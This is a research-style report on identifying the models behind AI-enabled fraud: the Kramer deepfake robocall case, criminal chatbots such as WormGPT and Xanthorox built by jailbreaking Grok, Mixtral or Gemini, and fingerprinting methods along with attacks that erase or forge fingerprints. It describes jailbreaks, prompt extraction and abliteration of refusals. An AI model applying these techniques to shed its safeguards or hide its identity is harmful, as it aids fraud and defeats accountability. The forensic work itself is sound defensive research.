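In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because his conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. The fake voice helped show his intent and was another reason for a heavier penalty, but the FCC would not have needed to identify the voice software because the offence was about the phone number. It took the identification from Pindrop and NBC, and left out Pindrop's qualification about systems with similar components.

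Kramer confirmed receiving notice of the proposed fine but didn't contest it, and later told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay. Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million.

In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. But a jury in Belknap County acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

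Kramer didn't deny that he was behind the calls. His defence, as Ramer describes it in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, was mostly that the offences didn't apply to what he had done. The Democratic National Committee hadn't approved the primary, so his lawyers called it a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law didn't cover. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in the primary. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning.

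Juries don't normally explain their verdicts, so it's impossible to know which of these arguments succeeded. The acquittal casts no doubt on the attribution, which was only one of the things prosecutors had to prove. The verdict also doesn't contradict the FCC, which applied a different law and faced no opposing argument.

Kramer also lost a civil case. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, joined its New Hampshire branch and three voters in suing him. He never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment on all four claims, under two federal and two state laws. The judgment awards damages to the three voters and bans Kramer from organising similar calls anywhere in the United States. Of the three proceedings against him, Kramer won only the one he contested. The League reports that Life and Voice Broadcasting settled and acknowledged that the calls "had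 the potential to intimidate voters".

### How much did the model matter?

The table compares how investigators obtained the main evidence in each case. "Legal power" here includes subpoenas and other court-backed demands for records.

| Evidence | Did it require legal power? | What it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's records of requests and pictures | No | The model and the owners of the stolen keys |
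| Code for de3u and the proxy | Probably not | Aliases |
| Links between those aliases and names | At least partly, but Microsoft gives no details | Four people |
| Audio of the robocall | No | ElevenLabs or similar software |
| ElevenLabs' account records | No, because the company searched its own | The recording's creator |
| Phone companies' records | Yes, in the FCC's investigation | Kramer |
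| Kramer's emails, texts and payments | Yes, for most of them | What he ordered and when |

In both cases, private companies could, without legal power, identify a model but had trouble identifying the operator. Microsoft had to sue before it could demand other companies' records, whereas the FCC could issue subpoenas itself. A witness can sometimes identify the operator voluntarily, as the magician did in an interview with NBC, although by then the FCC already had other evidence.

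Knowing the model helped Microsoft indirectly. The stolen access was to Microsoft's own service, so the company had records to search, customers to protect and grounds to sue. It would have had none of these if Storm-2139 had run an open model on its own servers. But knowing the model wasn't enough to identify individuals, since any of de3u's many users could have made a given DALL-E picture. The names seem to have come from aliases, legal discovery and perhaps informants.

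In New Hampshire, the FCC traced Kramer through phone records rather than the voice software. The records would have led to him even if he had hired a human impressionist. A subpoena to ElevenLabs would probably have identified the magician, who could then have named Kramer as his client, but that route was less direct.

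## Finding the model behind a criminal chatbot

Someone who finds a criminal chatbot for sale usually has only an advertisement, a Telegram account and the bot's replies to work from, not the server records Microsoft had in the Storm-2139 case. In the best-documented cases, the seller had only written a set of instructions for somebody else's model, although the advertisements often promise an independent AI with no safety rules.

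### Four products called WormGPT

WormGPT made criminal chatbots famous. Its creator, who used the alias "Last", announced it on the underground site Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, it ran on GPT-J, a small language model that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021 for anyone to download. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs identified "Last", and WormGPT closed the same day, which its developers blamed on the publicity.

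The public evidence that WormGPT used GPT-J seems to come mainly from its sellers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a forum post by the supposed developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot. The paper withholds the chatbot's name, but the description fits WormGPT. The developers wrote that they used GPT-J, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules). Sellers rarely criticise their own product, so the admission is fairly believable. But these sellers were complaining about press coverage and had a reason to make the product sound trivial.

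Other sellers soon reused the name WormGPT. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two "WormGPT" bots on Telegram. The account xzin0vich had advertised one on the criminal site BreachForums in October 2024, and the account keanu had advertised the other in February 2025. Both bots wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request.

Once Simonovich got past the restrictions on keanu's bot, its answers named Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He also obtained its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a wrapper sends to the model along with the customer's messages. The instructions were to play a character and bypass Grok's safety rules. A few days later he obtained a different version, in which the seller had tried to stop the bot from revealing its instructions.

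The instructions for xzin0vich's bot included the line "WormGPT should not answer the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot also gave correct details of Mixtral's design, such as the number of "experts", or specialised parts of the network, that handle each piece of text. Simonovich considered whether the line might be a leftover or a deliberate deception, but the design details helped persuade him, and he expressed high confidence that the bot ran on Mixtral.

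Those details are weaker evidence than they seem, because a language model can't inspect its own design and Mistral had published the figures. Another model trained on text about Mixtral could have repeated them once its instructions mentioned the name. Mixtral is still the most likely model, since the seller had no obvious reason to plant Mistral's name in text that customers weren't supposed to see. But "high confidence" is a little strong when all the evidence came from conversations with one bot.

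| Product sold as WormGPT | Reported model | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Last", 2023 | GPT-J | Sellers' statements |
| xzin0vich, October 2024 | Mixtral | Leaked instructions and design details |
| keanu, February 2025 | Grok | The bot's answers and leaked instructions |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | Unknown | None |

CyberScoop reported in November 2025 that the model behind WormGPT 4 was unknown. Its seller also offered the full source code, which might identify the model, since the code would have to contain the address of any outside model it used.

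Unit 42 says the original WormGPT established a brand for its successors and copycats. Anyone can use the name, so a shared name is very weak evidence that two bots share an operator, and the table shows that it doesn't identify a model either. The difference in models doesn't prove that the operators were different. One person could have run both the xzin0vich and keanu accounts, although nothing suggests it.

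### Xanthorox and Google's records

Xanthorox appeared on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. Its developer claimed that it ran on custom-built models and its own servers, without using OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro tested this claim in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They report that the bot readily revealed its hidden instructions, and that the same text appeared on several attempts. Much of it told the model to ignore guidelines and moral limits, and to play a flirtatious woman. The researchers wondered why someone who had trained their own model would need to jailbreak it. When they asked what the bot ran on, its answers repeatedly named Gemini Pro. These answers contradicted the advertising, because Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure.

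The bot also stated that it could handle 72,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, so the researchers inferred that it used Gemini Pro 1.0. That inference is doubtful because Google gave Gemini 1.0 a limit of about 32,000 tokens, a wrapper can set its own limit, and the bot may have invented the number. Sancho and colleagues were more cautious about the service as a whole and thought it might well use several models.

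They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models against its rules. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini, powered the service. The developer had combined them with open-source programs such as LibreChat-AI and Hexstrike AI. Google disabled the accounts and projects it linked to Xanthorox. It didn't name the other commercial models or say which version of Gemini the service had used.

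Google's evidence is stronger than Trend Micro's because any capable model can write "I am Gemini", whereas Google's records contain only requests that reached Google. The leaked instructions could have helped Google find the chatbot's requests, because a wrapper normally sends its instructions with each request and few unrelated customers would send the same long text about a flirtatious criminal assistant.

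A provider and an outside tester could get even better evidence by working together. Suppose the tester sends the bot a random string of 20 letters, and the same string reaches a Gemini account a second later. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a coincidence is practically impossible. The provider could also check that the tester received Gemini's answer, in case the wrapper sent the message to two models and used the other one's reply. Google doesn't say whether it did anything like this.

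Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may not belong to the operator, and can't show what else the service uses. If Google had found no trace of Xanthorox, the bot might still have been using Gemini through an account that Google didn't recognise.

### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The title is short for "malicious LLM (large language model) application". The models it found are now obsolete, but its methods are still useful. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering late 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish custom chatbots.

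An advertised chatbot may have no model behind it. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven of them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Other buyers reported the same experience with WormGPT. Its cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and money was still arriving five weeks after the service had supposedly closed.

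Identifying the model was often easy. The source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT showed which OpenAI models they used, and the pages on Poe and FlowGPT listed the model behind each project. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 projects.

For three services with less conclusive clues, the researchers built a classifier:

1. They chose six candidate models, based on those that criminal services and projects used most.
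2. They sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code, repeating every request six times at each of 21 settings for how random the answers should be. This produced 15,114 usable answers.
3. They converted the text and code in each answer into numbers and trained a neural network to tell the six models apart.
4. They ran the network on answers from the three services.

The network had a precision and recall of 0.87 on answers held back from its training. It was right about 87% of the time when it named a model, and it recognised about 87% of each model's answers. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The network matched DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to the open model Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.

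The 87% comes from tests on the candidate models themselves, so the network may have done worse on services that added their own instructions. It also had to choose one of the six models, even if the true one was not among them. But other evidence supported all three answers: DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's network traffic contained the label "gpt-3.5-turbo", and FreedomGPT's documentation led to a download of the Luna model. The researchers already had these clues, so this wasn't a blind test, though the agreement is reassuring.

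OpenAI unintentionally provided another test when it retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. Lin and colleagues attribute the end of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT to this. A chatbot that depends on a retired model stops working, even if its seller lied about which model it uses. But criminal chatbots often disappear for other reasons. Five of the nine had gone by March 2024, two of them because their websites had shut down. The timing therefore matters, and the study doesn't give the exact dates on which the three services failed.

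### Services with several models

A follow-up study shows that many services don't have a single upstream model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 52 web applications that used uncensored open models, mostly for sexual role-play. They found the models behind 30 of them by monitoring network traffic, and the rest from settings pages and users' discussions. Of the 52, 41 applications used more than one model, and in 37 the choices included models that were closed or still had their usual safety rules.

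One of these applications, an erotic role-play service called Muah.AI, had renamed two open models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". The researchers learned the models' real names from users on the service's Discord server. Customers with more expensive subscriptions could also use GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, so an investigator who bought the cheapest subscription would have missed those models.

A service can also give each model a different job. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that uses three. A small Llama model extracts payment details from stolen emails, and a larger one drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's style. Both run at the hosting company Groq. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for operators who don't speak English.

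Check Point Research thinks EvilTokens chose GPT-4o-mini partly because translation looks innocent to OpenAI. If so, OpenAI could confirm that the service used its model and still see little of the fraud. An identification is therefore more useful if it includes which task the model performed and when.

Branded criminal chatbots may also be becoming less common. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that discussion of these chatbots had declined since early 2024. Forum users had largely switched to jailbreaking mainstream models. In those cases, investigators may have no wrapper to examine, only a customer's account with the model provider.

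### How a wrapper can distort each clue

Models sometimes misidentify themselves even when nobody intends to deceive. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models with a set of 77 questions and found that seven of the models (26%) made an error about their identity in at least one answer. The most common error was about who had created the model, and models almost never got their own names wrong. A bot that names the same model in many separate conversations deserves more trust than one that does so once.

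A chatbot's wrong answer about which model it is doesn't prove that one company is secretly using another's model. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had earlier appeared to say that OpenAI developed it, which iFlytek blamed on overlapping training data. Li and colleagues compared the writing of models that misidentified themselves with that of the models they had claimed to be, found clear differences, and concluded that the false claims were hallucinations. The comparison was rough because it relied on how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. It also can't rule out that one model learned from another's answers.

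By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question correctly, so a developer can evidently train a model to give a fixed answer. Someone selling a wrapper around another company's model can attempt the same with one line of instructions, and the study didn't test models with a seller's instructions added. A chatbot's answer is therefore more convincing when it contradicts the seller's advertising, as Xanthorox's did, than when it makes the product sound better.

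Leaked instructions are usually close to the real text. In the 2024 study, Lin and colleagues tested their method of recovering instructions on 143 projects whose instructions were already public, and reported a 93% success rate. But authentic instructions can name the wrong model. A seller may have switched models without updating the text, copied the text from another bot, or added a false name as a decoy. When an investigator obtains two versions, as Simonovich did with keanu's bot, the seller may have edited the text, or the model may have hallucinated part of it.

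Refusals are a weaker clue. Some models decline requests in characteristic phrases, and a jailbroken model may still use one. But sellers try to remove refusals, often successfully. In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found that open models answered far more harmful requests after "abliteration", a technique that disables the internal pattern behind refusals. The share rose from about 13% to 68%. A wrapper can also add its own refusals, and a model trained on another model's answers may have learned its phrases.

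An error message may include the name of the provider or of a retired model if the wrapper passes it on unchanged, but a careful seller will replace it with a generic or false one. The format of a response is less useful. One API, an intermediary program that many resellers use, converts answers from different providers into OpenAI's format, so a reply that looks like OpenAI's could come from almost any model.

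Response speed depends on the hardware, the distance to the server and the number of other users, and a wrapper can add a delay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of resold access to commercial models, treats unusual speed or metadata as a sign that a service differs from the official one, but not as evidence of which model produced the response.

Confirmation from the provider is the hardest clue to fake. A wrapper can still mislead the provider about how important the provider's model is by sending that model only harmless tasks, as EvilTokens may do with OpenAI.

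### What the identification is good for

The most immediate use of identifying the model is to tell its provider, which can cut off the service's access, as Google did with Xanthorox. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes Simonovich saying that xAI could theoretically look for the known system prompts and revoke the keys of accounts that send them. He expected a cat-and-mouse game, since a seller can rewrite the prompts and get another key. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered The Record's requests for comment, and CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* also reports no reply.

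Cutting off xzin0vich's bot would be harder because Mixtral is an open model, so Mistral may have no account to close. If the seller rents a hosted copy, as EvilTokens does with Llama, the hosting company could cut it off instead. The developer of an open model might also be able to claim that the seller broke its licence. In the 2025 study, 25 of the 52 applications used models commercially when the licences didn't allow it. An anonymous seller probably has little to fear from a licence claim unless somebody identifies them.

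Once investigators identify the model, they also know which company may have records. Xanthorox's developer promised customers privacy, but at least some of their requests went to Google. The police could ask Google for any records it had kept about the accounts used to send them, including payments and logins.

A shared model is weak evidence of a common operator. The most popular uncensored model in the 2025 study, MythoMax-L2-13b, powered 18 of the 52 applications. By the earlier rule for shared suppliers, finding it behind two services has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which raises the chance of a common operator from 1% to about 3%.

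Shared instructions can be better evidence, but only if they are private. The instructions behind EscapeGPT resembled a public jailbreak that told the model to act as an "evil confidant", so two bots with that text may have nothing in common except its source. If both bots instead had the same long, unpublished instructions with the same spelling mistakes, they would be much more likely to have a common operator, unless the author had sold the text or another seller had extracted it from the first bot.

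## Laboratory tests of text-model fingerprints

The classifier that Lin and colleagues used on criminal chatbots distinguished among six models, all now obsolete. Other researchers have built more general ways to fingerprint text models, mostly for security testing or commercial disputes, such as when a company charges for one model but serves a cheaper one. Investigators of fraud or propaganda can use these methods, but the published accuracies were measured under much easier conditions than those of a real case.

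### Live services and leftover text

Active fingerprinting needs a service that still answers questions. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. The tester draws a limited number of questions from a larger stock.
2. She sends them to the service and collects the answers.
3. A decision rule takes the answers and returns a verdict on whether the service is running the claimed model.

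Methods differ mainly in the set of questions they use and in their decision rule. Some rules pick a name from a list instead of returning yes or no.

Passive fingerprinting has only the third step. The investigator has a batch of scam emails or fake news articles that somebody else generated with a model. She doesn't know the prompts, the model's hidden instructions or how much a person edited the text, and she can't get more output from the model. Most abuse cases allow only passive fingerprinting because victims keep the messages but rarely have access to the system that generated them. Criminal chatbots are an exception, since an investigator can buy a subscription and query them directly.

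### Naming the model behind a live service

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever instructions its operator has added. Good candidates included questions about who created the model, harmful requests that provoke a refusal, and sentences that mix languages. From a pool of about 50, the researchers chose eight that worked well together. A small neural network then compares a service's eight answers with those of known models.

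In the main test, the network had to choose among 42 models that were popular in 2024. The test used hidden instructions and randomness settings that weren't used in the network's training. The network was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

Accuracy fell to 81.2% for models that were in the reference database but not in the training data. When a model might also be missing from the database, a separate check tested whether it was there and was right a little over 82% of the time.

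Other researchers got much worse results from LLMmap on harder tasks. Li and colleagues compared it with their own method, AdaptPrint. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to look for a model's parent, meaning the model it was made from.

| Tester | Task | LLMmap's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Choose between 42 models | 95.3% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Choose between 12 models, with reference answers collected under many sets of instructions | 57.4% correct |
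| Li and colleagues | Choose between 27 models, with reference answers collected under one general instruction | 36.6% correct |
| *Beyond QA Matching* | Find a model's parent | 5 of 22 correct |

The three poor results come from work that proposes rival methods, so the testers had little reason to make LLMmap perform as well as it could. But the hidden instructions probably explain much of the drop in the two tests by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues took ten sets of instructions from chatbots in the style of real services, and these were on average more than eight times as long as those borrowed from LLMmap. The instructions behind Xanthorox were probably more like the longer ones.

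LLMmap's questions are also easy to spot. A filter that blocks questions outside a service's subject stopped 133 of 144 of them when Li and colleagues tested it. Pasquini and colleagues found that a service could cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half by disguising its answers to two kinds of question, although a tester could recover most of the lost accuracy by switching to other questions.

AdaptPrint avoids these filters by asking about the service's own subject, so that a pet-care bot gets a question about pets. It then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

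- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote.
- The service and the candidate both answer a follow-up question about the service's first answer.

The second comparison relies on a model usually assigning higher probability to its own text than other models do. AdaptPrint scores every comparison for similar meaning and shared runs of words, adds up the scores and selects the candidate with the highest total.

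Li and colleagues tested this on 12 models, each under 18 sets of instructions. With three starting questions, which require only six queries to the service, AdaptPrint identified the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. With one starting question, it was right 56–66% of the time. It was least accurate on Xiaomi's MiMo, because MiMo's long answers share proportionally fewer phrases with the service's. A wrapper that requires very short answers might cause a similar problem.

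None of the 27 candidates is a Claude model, so AdaptPrint with this list could not name the model in any of Anthropic's cases. It can return "none of these" when its two best candidates score almost equally, but this also rejects some correct matches. The method also assumes that one model answers all the questions, which wouldn't be true of a service that sends different requests to different models.

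Li and colleagues also used AdaptPrint on a real chatbot, a programming assistant on the website Poe, and correctly identified its model as GPT-4o mini. This is only one success, and the chatbot's page had already disclosed the model.

### Is this the model the seller promised?

Sometimes a tester suspects one particular model and has a trusted copy of it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The tester puts the same questions to the service and to the copy, then works out whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The two sets will differ a little even if they did, because models choose their words partly at random. The test therefore measures:

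distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same question. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same character (or the same token, if the tester can see tokens). If both sets have the same source, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The tester can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and measuring the distance each time.

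Gao and colleagues' test used 25 questions, with an average of ten answers to each. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, it typically detected 77.4% of cases in which somebody had compressed or watermarked the model. It detected every case in which a different model had replaced the original, except for swaps between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial services that sold access to four Llama models. The test flagged 11 because their answers differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

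The audit is now too old to be evidence about those companies' current services. Even at the time, a flag didn't prove that a provider had substituted another model, because compression or a settings error can also change the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers and one that passed every test. The researchers published their code, so others can repeat the comparison.

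This test is less useful for a criminal chatbot. A match would be informative, but the wrapper's hidden instructions could cause a mismatch unless the investigator could give her trusted copy the same instructions. When Li and colleagues used the test to identify which of 27 models was behind a wrapper, it was right only 7.5% of the time, partly because many candidates received the same score.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that needs only one answer from the service to each question. The tester checks how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks each word in the service's answer. If the service runs the same model, these ranks should follow a predictable pattern. The tester has to see the copy's internal probabilities, which is easy with an open model on her own computer but often impossible with a closed one.

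An even easier clue to collect is the number of tokens that a service reports for each question, which customers often see because they pay by the token. Two services whose models divide text in the same way should report the same counts, apart from a fixed addition for hidden instructions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these counts could show that two services run models from the same family. It scored a pair of services by the share of 30 texts for which the difference between their counts had its most common value.

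Chen chose a threshold that perfectly separated same-family from different-family pairs in a set of 12 pairs of services. The same threshold did much worse on 12 new pairs. Six of these gave no usable result because services limited the number of requests, left out the counts or weren't available to the account. The test correctly identified two of the four usable same-family pairs and both different-family pairs, but two different-family pairs are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate. A dishonest reseller could also change the counts.

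### Text without a chatbot

A passive classifier learns the patterns in each model's writing from examples. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an existing text-embedding model on the output of known language models. It could then predict with very high accuracy which of those language models had written a new text, across several sets of prompts and combinations of models.

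Zhang and colleagues later trained classifiers of this kind on answers to ordinary chat questions and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the models involved. The classifiers for Google's Gemma 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B recognised almost 99% of those models' answers, and wrongly attributed to them about 7% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family. The classifier for Microsoft's Phi-3 medium recognised only 77% of that model's answers, and wrongly attributed to it 29% of the answers from the smaller Phi-3 mini.

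These classifiers still need a lot of text from every candidate model. They also learn from unedited output, but a propagandist may translate or rewrite that output before posting it. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites studies in which stylistic traces revealed the source even after paraphrasing or translation, but its summary gives no success rates.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the study closest to a fraud investigation. A "detective" chatbot held ordinary conversations with other chatbots on subjects such as customer support and negotiation. This is still active testing, but a scammer is less likely to notice an ordinary conversation than a list of strange questions. A classifier based on words, characters and punctuation identified the correct model out of six 98% of the time. It even distinguished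 between two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95% accuracy.

The list of six is short, and the method needs about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions, which nobody can collect for every criminal's private instructions. White and colleagues therefore built a second tool, which compares two conversations and estimates whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. It doesn't identify the model, but it works on instructions that are new to it.

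This tool could help determine whether campaigns share an operator. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a pair of conversations with the same agent scores higher than a pair with different agents. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tool scored 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50.

White and colleagues also give the rates at particular thresholds, from which likelihood ratios can be calculated. With one conversation from each agent, the tool linked 37% of the pairs that shared an agent and 9.5% of those that didn't, a ratio of about 4. With 50 conversations each, it linked 76% and 7.3%, a ratio of about 10. Both ratios apply to whether the agents share instructions, not whether they share an operator.

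The tool performed considerably worse on shorter conversations. In a separate test on one model, its AUC was 0.87 with three of the chatbot's replies, 0.82 with two and 0.69 with only the first. When a different model rewrote every reply, the AUC fell by about 0.10, but combining ten pairs of conversations brought it back up to 0.94.

The researchers also tried the tool on 411 conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. It scored 0.96, largely because the scammers had sent identical messages in different conversations. Once the researchers removed the repeated messages, it scored 0.81 (the paper's introduction gives 0.87). The test counted a match as correct only if both conversations came from the same contacting identity, so if one gang used several identities, a link between them would have counted as an error. Nobody knew which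 model had written the messages, or whether one had, so the result provides no evidence about how well the method identifies models.

### Parents, children and siblings

People most often change an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, for instance to remove its refusals or teach it a fraudster's style. The fine-tuned model is a child of the original model, and two children of the same parent are siblings.

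Fine-tuning changes a model's answers enough for a sensitive test to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after one pass their test could distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. But when the researchers measured the distances between 13 models, members of the same family were usually closer together than models of similar size from different families.

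These two findings explain why LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it identified about 85% of the time. It often confused the model with Smaug, a version that Abacus.AI had fine-tuned. An investigator who gets a match with Llama should therefore allow that the service may run one of the many models fine-tuned from it. This matters a great deal if she wants to show that two sites run the same private copy, though it may not if she only wants to know whether the operator used an open model.

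AdaptPrint could often identify the model from which another had been fine-tuned. Li and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each at six randomness settings, and it identified the original model in eight of the 12 tests. Because the tests covered only two versions of one model, they are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of ZeroPrint, a method that compares how models' answers change when a question changes slightly. The tester swaps a few words in the question for close synonyms and measures how much the answer changes. After several swaps, she can estimate the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the gradient of a single unit in a neural network contains more information about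 the unit's internal weight than the unit's output does.

Researchers tested ZeroPrint on 149 versions of seven base models. Developers had fine-tuned some versions, merged some with other models and given others new instructions. Each fingerprint took 200 queries. The results below show how well the methods distinguished related pairs of models from unrelated ones.

| Method | AUC | Related pairs found when 1% of unrelated pairs are wrongly linked |
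|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.63 | 25% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.66 | 33% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.72 | 37% |
| REEF, which looks inside the models | 0.90 | 63% |

ZeroPrint was the best of the three black-box methods, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the related pairs. If 5% of services ran a relative of a given model, about 66% of its positive results would be correct. Its AUC rose to 0.78 when it used 600 queries instead of 200.

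Shao and colleagues also report that the fingerprints of two models hardly changed when another program rewrote the test questions. They measured only how similar each fingerprint was to its original, and didn't repeat the comparison with unrelated models. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate. The program also rewrote only the questions, whereas a fraudster is more likely to rewrite the answers.

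A distilled model inherits different traits than a fine-tuned one because it never has its teacher's weights. Pasquini and colleagues found that two open models, OpenChat 3.5 and SOLAR, wrongly described themselves as OpenAI products. They attribute such errors mainly to training on other models' output. LLMmap could still tell both models apart from OpenAI's, identifying each correctly about 98% of the time.

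However, LLMmap's list of candidates included both students. If a list contains the teacher but not the student, the teacher may well be the closest match. This complicates any check of Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, because Kimi's answers could resemble Claude's as a result of either a relay or distillation. ZeroPrint's benchmark includes distilled models, but its main results combine them with all the other versions, so they don't show how often a test mistakes a student for its teacher.

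### Removing a fingerprint and forging one

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to fool the test. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, instead attacked ten schemes that developers can use to prove that a model is theirs. Most of the schemes rely on secret questions to which the model gives a distinctive reply. The developer either trains the model to give these replies or searches for questions that already produce them. The paper assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model, sells access to it and wants to hide where it came from. A criminal who runs an open model on a private server is in the same position.

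The attacks defeated every attempted check for eight of the schemes, 94% of the checks for another, and 65% for the tenth, which uses a watermark. The abstract's claim that the attacks bypassed all ten "completely" is therefore slightly overstated. Still, a developer could hardly rely on any of these schemes against a determined attacker, especially since the altered models remained useful to ordinary customers.

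The schemes failed partly because many of them depend on one exact reply or use questions so unnatural that the host can recognise them. The experiment didn't include LLMmap or similar classifiers, which Nasery and colleagues criticise for being able to distinguish only between a fixed set of models.

Forging a fingerprint may be worse than removing one, because it gives the investigator a wrong answer instead of no answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a dishonest provider could cheaply train a small model to pass as a larger one, an attack they call GhostPrint. The attacker knows what kind of questions the tester will ask and how she will judge the answers, but not the exact questions.

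The table shows how often each test accepted the small model as the larger one, before and after this training. "Style classifier" refers to the kind of classifier described in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*.

| Small model and the one it imitates | LLMmap | Style classifier | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
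| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

LLMmap accepted the genuine Gemma 7B 92% of the time, slightly less often than it accepted the imitation. But it was almost impossible to fool when the small model came from a different family, the case in which the style classifier did worst, so a tester would be wise to use both. Using both wouldn't give full protection, because Zhang and colleagues also trained models against all three tests at once, and these models still passed LLMmap 77–86% of the time and the style classifier 51–58%.

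The paper's mathematics helps to explain these results. It first shows that perfect imitation is impossible. A small model that has had only cheap extra training can't reproduce everything a larger one does, so some differences will always remain. Two theorems then show why a tester may not find them:

- If the test questions are few or similar, the imitator has only a narrow range of behaviour to copy, and its errors within that range can be very small.
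- If the classifier is weak, it notices only a few features of the answers. The imitator can match those features exactly while it differs in everything else.

The proofs cover only one table of weights inside a model, so they can't predict how often a whole model will pass. They do suggest that a tester should ask varied questions and keep them secret.

She could also test what the model can do. The imitation of Gemma 7B scored 38% on a general-knowledge exam, about the same as before its training, while the real Gemma 7B scored 59%. All the models in this experiment were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the attack works between leading models.

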